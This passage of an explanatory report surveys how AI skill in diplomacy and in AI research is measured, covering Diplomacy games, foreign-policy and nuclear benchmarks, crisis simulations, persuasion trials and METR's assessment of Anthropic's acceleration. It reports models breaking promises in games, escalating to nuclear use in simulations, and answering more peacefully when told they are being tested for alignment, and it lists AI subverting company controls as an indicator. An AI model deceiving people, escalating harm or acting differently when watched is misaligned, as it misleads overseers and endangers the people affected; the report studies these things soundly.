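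One experiment by Duffy and colleagues suggests that this score can penalise good diplomacy. With negotiation allowed, o3 beat Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Without negotiation, its lead grew to 3.1. Yet o3 had kept much better relations with the other players than Kimi K2. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these relations made o3 less likely to take territory from allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also switches negotiation off, to check whether a model can play the game at all. Testing every model with and without negotiation would help to separate its negotiating skill from its tactical skill.

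Instructions also made a large difference. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to call for constant attack, one small model's wins rose from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10.

The harness also tracks broken promises. In a smaller sample of eight games per model, an AI judge compared what models promised with what they did next. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. Breaking promises may be sensible in a game that ends in 1925, but a foreign ministry that broke half its promises would soon struggle to find negotiating partners.

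The game also leaves out most of the ways in which both sides of a negotiation can gain. Suppose two countries are negotiating over tariffs and fishing rights. Country A values getting its way on tariffs at 80 points and on fishing at 20, and country B values them the other way round:

| Deal | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A decides tariffs, B decides fishing | 80 | 80 | 160 |
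| A gets its way on both | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A good negotiator finds deals that benefit both sides. In Diplomacy, two allies can both gain supply centres, but once the neutral centres are gone, they can do so only at a third player's expense.

### Questions without right answers

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) tested seven models on questions about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, and the researchers varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and thinks its forces in the area are at least equal to its neighbour's. The model must advise it either to accept the border or to send troops into the disputed land.

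Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the only options were force and no force, those three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The available options also affected the results, since Gemini mostly recommended threats once the researchers added them as a middle option.

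These are preferences, and Jensen and colleagues say that the benchmark has no ground truth. A model that always advised restraint would look safe but would be a bad adviser to a country about to be invaded. The differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. Recommending force more often to the United States than to India could be a bias, or it could reflect the difference in their military power.

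An overlapping team tested how stable such preferences are. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 nuclear scenarios to eight newer models, asking each question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Models gave the same answer all five times on 43% of the escalation questions, and at least four times on 67%. On the remaining third, a single answer is weak evidence of what a model prefers, let alone of its skill.

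Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They may have been predicting what North Korea would do instead of working out what it should do, and multiple-choice answers can't show which they were doing.

### Simulated crises

In a simulation, at least, a model's choices affect the situations it faces later. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models act as the decision-makers of rival nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. The models other than GPT-4 seldom de-escalated, even in neutral scenarios, where people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had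 similar results.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). It pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 nuclear crises, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

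A deadline reversed the ranking of the two strongest models:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne acknowledges that there were very few games. The games with different deadlines also involved different crises, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the reversal. But the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on any single ranking of the models' strategic skill.

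Winning is also a strange measure of skill here. Under Payne's rules, the side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and a big enough lead ends the game. Neither side can win by reaching a settlement, so the models' refusal to concede is partly what the rules reward. The simulation has random accidents, which can only make an action more aggressive. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action both times, while Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

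The models may also have treated the crises as games. A player who knows that nobody will die has little reason to fear losing a city. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such simulations produce data about language models but provide little information about how human leaders would act. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Private discussions in which officials doubt their own threats rarely end up in training data.

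Payne answers a related objection, that his Cold War-style descriptions of the two states primed the models to behave as they did. He notes that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that the three behaved very differently when given the same descriptions. This is a reasonable defence of the descriptions, but it doesn't rule out that all three models were playing to win a game, each in its own way.

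In the later paper *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, and civilian deaths had the largest effect for the other three. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. Models are rarely told so directly that they are being tested, and the effect may be smaller when they have to infer it. Still, a model that seems peaceful in an evaluation may give different advice when a government uses it.

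### Persuading real people

Persuasion is easier to measure because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first three, AI systems and human persuaders argued in text for positions on British policy. The experts could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table gives the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

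| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

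This is much better evidence of skill than any of the games or questionnaires provide, because the people on the other side were real, the researchers fixed their main comparisons in advance, and experts attempted the same task. But the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion was also more closely correlated with the number of factual claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate ones, and a trade negotiator with a team of lawyers would have time to check those claims.

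The effects also faded within months, and agreements between governments usually have to last longer than that. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

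Persuasion is only part of negotiation. The participants had nothing to trade and no government to answer to, and they lost nothing by agreeing with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better against the AI than the people they tested.

### What would a valid test look like?

A valid test of negotiation needs counterparts who have something of their own to lose. A foreign ministry could start with small, frequent negotiations, such as those over supply contracts or airline landing rights, and randomly choose which of its teams get help from an AI. If ordinary teams succeed half the time and AI raises that to 60%, a trial needs about 400 negotiations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A ministry couldn't run such a trial on peace talks because it doesn't conduct 800 comparable ones.

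The two sides would also have to agree in advance on what counts as success. Each could give a neutral evaluator a sealed list of what it wants and how much each item is worth to it. The evaluator could then score the deal by the total value it created and by each side's share, as in the example of tariffs and fishing rights. Negotiators might exaggerate on their lists, so the evaluator should also check a year or two later whether both sides have kept the deal and would negotiate with each other again. This check would count against an AI that won by making promises it later broke.

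For rare events such as wars and major treaties, forecasts are a more practical test. Suppose an AI gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting six months and a diplomat gives it 60%. A common way to score them is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the ceasefire lasted and 0 means that it didn't:

| Result | AI's penalty | Diplomat's penalty |
|---|---|---|
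| The ceasefire lasts | (0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04 | (0.6 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.16 |
| The ceasefire collapses | (0.8 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64 | (0.6 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36 |

A single ceasefire forecast can't show who has better judgment, but over a few hundred forecasts the better judge should have the lower average penalty. The outcomes would provide the correct answers that the foreign-policy benchmarks lack, though a good forecaster could still be a poor negotiator. Evaluators can also check forecasts only for the policy a government actually chose. If an AI warns that sanctions will fail and the government drops them, nobody will know whether the warning was right.

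## How can AI's contribution to AI research be measured?

Measuring AI's contribution to AI research is unusual because the system being tested may help build its successor and write the successor's tests. A forecaster who misjudges AI's skill at AI research will also misjudge how fast its other skills, such as diplomacy, will improve. A few companies hold most of the best evidence, and they have reasons to hide it from competitors and to make it look good to investors.

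The published figures also measure different things: how well AI does a research task alone, how much faster a researcher works with it, how much faster a company's research goes, or how much faster the company's models improve. Code per engineer may rise eightfold while the pace of progress rises twofold or less.

### Benchmarks of AI research

Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 shaped how researchers test AI on research tasks. One of them, OpenAI's MLE-bench, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The AI trains a model on each competition's data and earns a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entrants. In October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

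METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster without changing its result. A working but mediocre solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of late 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high.

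PaperBench, also from OpenAI, measures how well an AI can reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without seeing the authors' code. The papers' authors helped break the work into 8,316 small requirements, and an AI judge grades each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% in early 2025. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

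Much of this kind of testing is now too easy for today's models. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This test has no maximum score, but the result depends on how slow the starting code was. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these figures, which the company published days after filing to go public.

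*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out the choice of what to research. Some evidence on that choice comes from a study it cites, in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Models' results were less impressive on METR's newer tasks, which involved designing evaluations and judging arguments.

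### Do people work faster with AI?

A benchmark score doesn't measure how much time AI saves a researcher who has to explain the task and check the answer. METR measured this directly in a 2025 trial with sixteen experienced programmers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

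The trial covered few programmers, who used early-2025 tools on large codebases they already knew well, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. The lasting result is that skilled people couldn't tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten of the original developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers the reduction was 4%, and the interval again included zero. METR considered both figures too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to work without AI on some tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are probably the tasks on which it saves the most time.

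Better AI therefore makes this kind of trial harder to run. As a cheaper alternative, METR (2026) had an AI judge read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold across people. But people choose to use AI where it helps most, and for things they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who needs two charts but makes ten in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but isn't producing ten times as much value. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey.

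Surveys remain the weakest option. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence of that. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

In November, METR piloted a design that does not require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4). Evaluators could link such comparisons, as the ECI links benchmarks, to track gains from one model to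 the next. However, errors would multiply along the chain, and the pilot used a single task with a clear score, the kind AI does best.

### From faster people to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code as they had before AI wrote most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Suppose writing code used to fill half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, while everything else takes as long as before. The researcher then works

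1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8 times as fast.

Some of the extra code may also have no research value. One possible reason METR (2026) gives for the eightfold figure is that researchers produce such code because having AI write it is fun.

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, treats a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to staff doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. His model of research progress is a case of the production function used earlier, with an elasticity of 1:

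software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If research compute stays the same, making researchers K times as fast speeds up software progress by K<sup>0.55</sup>:

| Researchers' speed | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times |

The second row matches a guess in METR's July note that research as a whole would go twice as fast when researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, though, and companies haven't published the data needed to estimate them well.

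### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evaluators can instead measure how fast models improve and then ask how much of the change is due to AI. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

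The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024:

| Basis | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

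METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that this explanation fails once unreleased internal models are included.

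METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If models are improving at twice the old pace, they would improve at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

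Outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure, so it is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, to avoid helping other developers. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. However, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

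Cotra works out what METR's estimate would imply for researchers. Suppose software improvements normally supply a share *s* of progress and growth in training compute supplies the rest at its old pace. For overall progress to double, software progress has to speed up by a factor *x*, where

s × x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s.

An even split gives 3, and a software share of two-thirds gives 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which means squaring the factor, so researchers would have to be 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10 times as fast by now because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

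In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up as high as 12 times in October. Cotra finds the polls' agreement with her own estimate striking, but it is limited support, because she calls that estimate very uncertain and the 2025 trial showed that people judge their own speed-up badly. METR gave the polls little weight.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In its August risk report, it said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was probably too high, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk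 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The measurement is so uncertain that a company near a threshold can defend either claim, that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

### AI or more chips?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but research compute could still explain part of it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand research compute as AI made researchers more productive, and that if it did, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

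He uses Greenblatt's formula. With labour L and research compute C, one more unit of compute adds progress in proportion to

0.45 × (L/C)<sup>0.55</sup>.

If AI makes L four times as large, another chip becomes 4<sup>0.55</sup> = 2.1 times as useful. A company that can buy chips at a constant price should keep buying until the ratio L/C is back where it was, so C also grows fourfold. Software progress then speeds up by

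4<sup>0.55</sup> × 4<sup>0.45</sup> = 2.14 × 1.87 = 4.

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that comes from AI and 45% from compute. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and everything else for the remaining 20%.

The result depends on how far research compute really grew. A constant price is unlikely when chips are scarce and every chip used for experiments is one that can't train a model or serve a customer. If researchers became four times as fast, the shares would be:

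| Extra growth in research compute | AI's share | Research compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% |
| 2-fold | 57% | 23% |
| 4-fold | 44% | 36% |

AI's share is below half only if research compute grew by at least 2.8 times more than it would have without AI. That may have happened, but Anthropic has not published the number.

The two shares also measure different effects. If Anthropic moved chips into research because AI had made experiments easy to design, then neither change would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% is a fair estimate of what removing AI would undo. A cap on research compute would remove only the effect of the chips and leave the AI in place. Tadepalli's calculation shows how much such a cap could achieve, and he concludes that this result strengthens the case for caps.

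### Reports from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

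The News International reported that, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. His statement and the October report's could both be true. Google released several stronger models between the two, and AI could also contribute a great deal while the overall pace stays constant, if discoveries are getting harder to make. But he gave no number, so the October report is better evidence for the period it covers.

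The gap between Google and Anthropic may be real, since Anthropic has concentrated on programming. It may also arise because each company used its own index. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers combined falls between the two companies' figures.

Naam compares benchmark projections with real work inside OpenAI and Google. By his estimate, a projection from ECI scores gave the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). In a fairer comparison, which uses the same models on both sides, the projected horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply.

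One of the three objections he discusses is that the ECI may be a poor basis for projecting horizons. This seems right, because 26.7 hours is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR's own measurements become unreliable. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could matter for forecasts, but it can't explain a gap between two measurements of the same model.

The last objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is stronger than it sounds. A request may depend on a missing file or an idea that doesn't work. If such tasks fail whatever their length, they leave the AI very little room for other failures before it drops below 80%. Using the curve from the worked example of METR's method, with a slope of 0.85, the effect on the measured horizon is:

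| Tasks that no system could do | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 34 | 1.8 |

If 19% of OpenAI's internal tasks were impossible, that alone could produce a 33-fold gap. Comparing 50% horizons would be a good test of this explanation, because impossible tasks hardly affect them. Differences in who was timed may also contribute to the gap. METR times contractors, who are much slower than people who already know the code. If the internal figures reflect how quickly a company's own experts work, they would be much shorter.

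Neither explanation accounts for slow growth, since a constant error leaves the growth rate unchanged. Naam's evidence on growth is therefore harder to dismiss than his evidence on the size of the gap, though it covers only a few months. Staff may also have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down its success rate. OpenAI could check this by running an old model and a new one on the same sample of internal tasks.

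### Which indicators would help?

Companies could publish figures that make these disputes easier to settle. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three and reports Anthropic's own figures for them at one point in time. The first is the share of AI research that AI does. This would show how far automation has gone, but the share depends on what counts as a unit of research. AI might do 95% of the work by volume while people make the few decisions that determine whether a model is any good.

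The second measure is how well people oversee what AI agents do on the company's systems. It would show whether people could notice and stop a mistake, although a high review rate is weak evidence of this if reviewers approve everything. The third measure, how the company allocates its compute, is the most relevant to Tadepalli's argument because figures going back to 2025 would show whether research compute grew unusually fast. A company could still change its research total by relabelling jobs, since the same job can be called a large experiment or a small training run. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such measures.

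Chan and colleagues propose a longer list, which includes AI research benchmarks, trials and staff surveys. These are some of the others:

| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from writing code to checking it | Checking may grow because AI makes more mistakes, not because it does more work |
| Number of researchers | Steady progress with fewer people would suggest replacement | A company may hire more people because AI makes each one more valuable |
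| Capital share, the part of research spending that goes on compute and other capital instead of staff | A rise would suggest that machines are taking over work | Dearer chips raise it and higher salaries lower it, with no change in who does the work |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has moved from routine work to choosing directions | A person may formally decide but always follow the AI's advice |
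| Reviews of past oversight | How many AI errors got past the people checking | Reviewers may miss the same errors again |
| Incidents of AI subverting controls | Whether AI acts against the company's rules | Worse monitoring produces fewer reports |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much a company trusts its systems | Agents may not use a permission, or may get round a missing one |

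Chan and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together because none of them tracks automation perfectly. If AI made more of the important decisions while reviews found more errors in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. Safety research may speed up less because its results are harder to score, and a single company-wide figure would hide the difference.

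Commercial secrecy limits how much of this information will become public. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication only as industry totals, and that outsiders estimate headcount and compute from public sources. Industry totals would protect each company's secrets but could hide the most important case, in which one developer speeds up sharply while the others don't.
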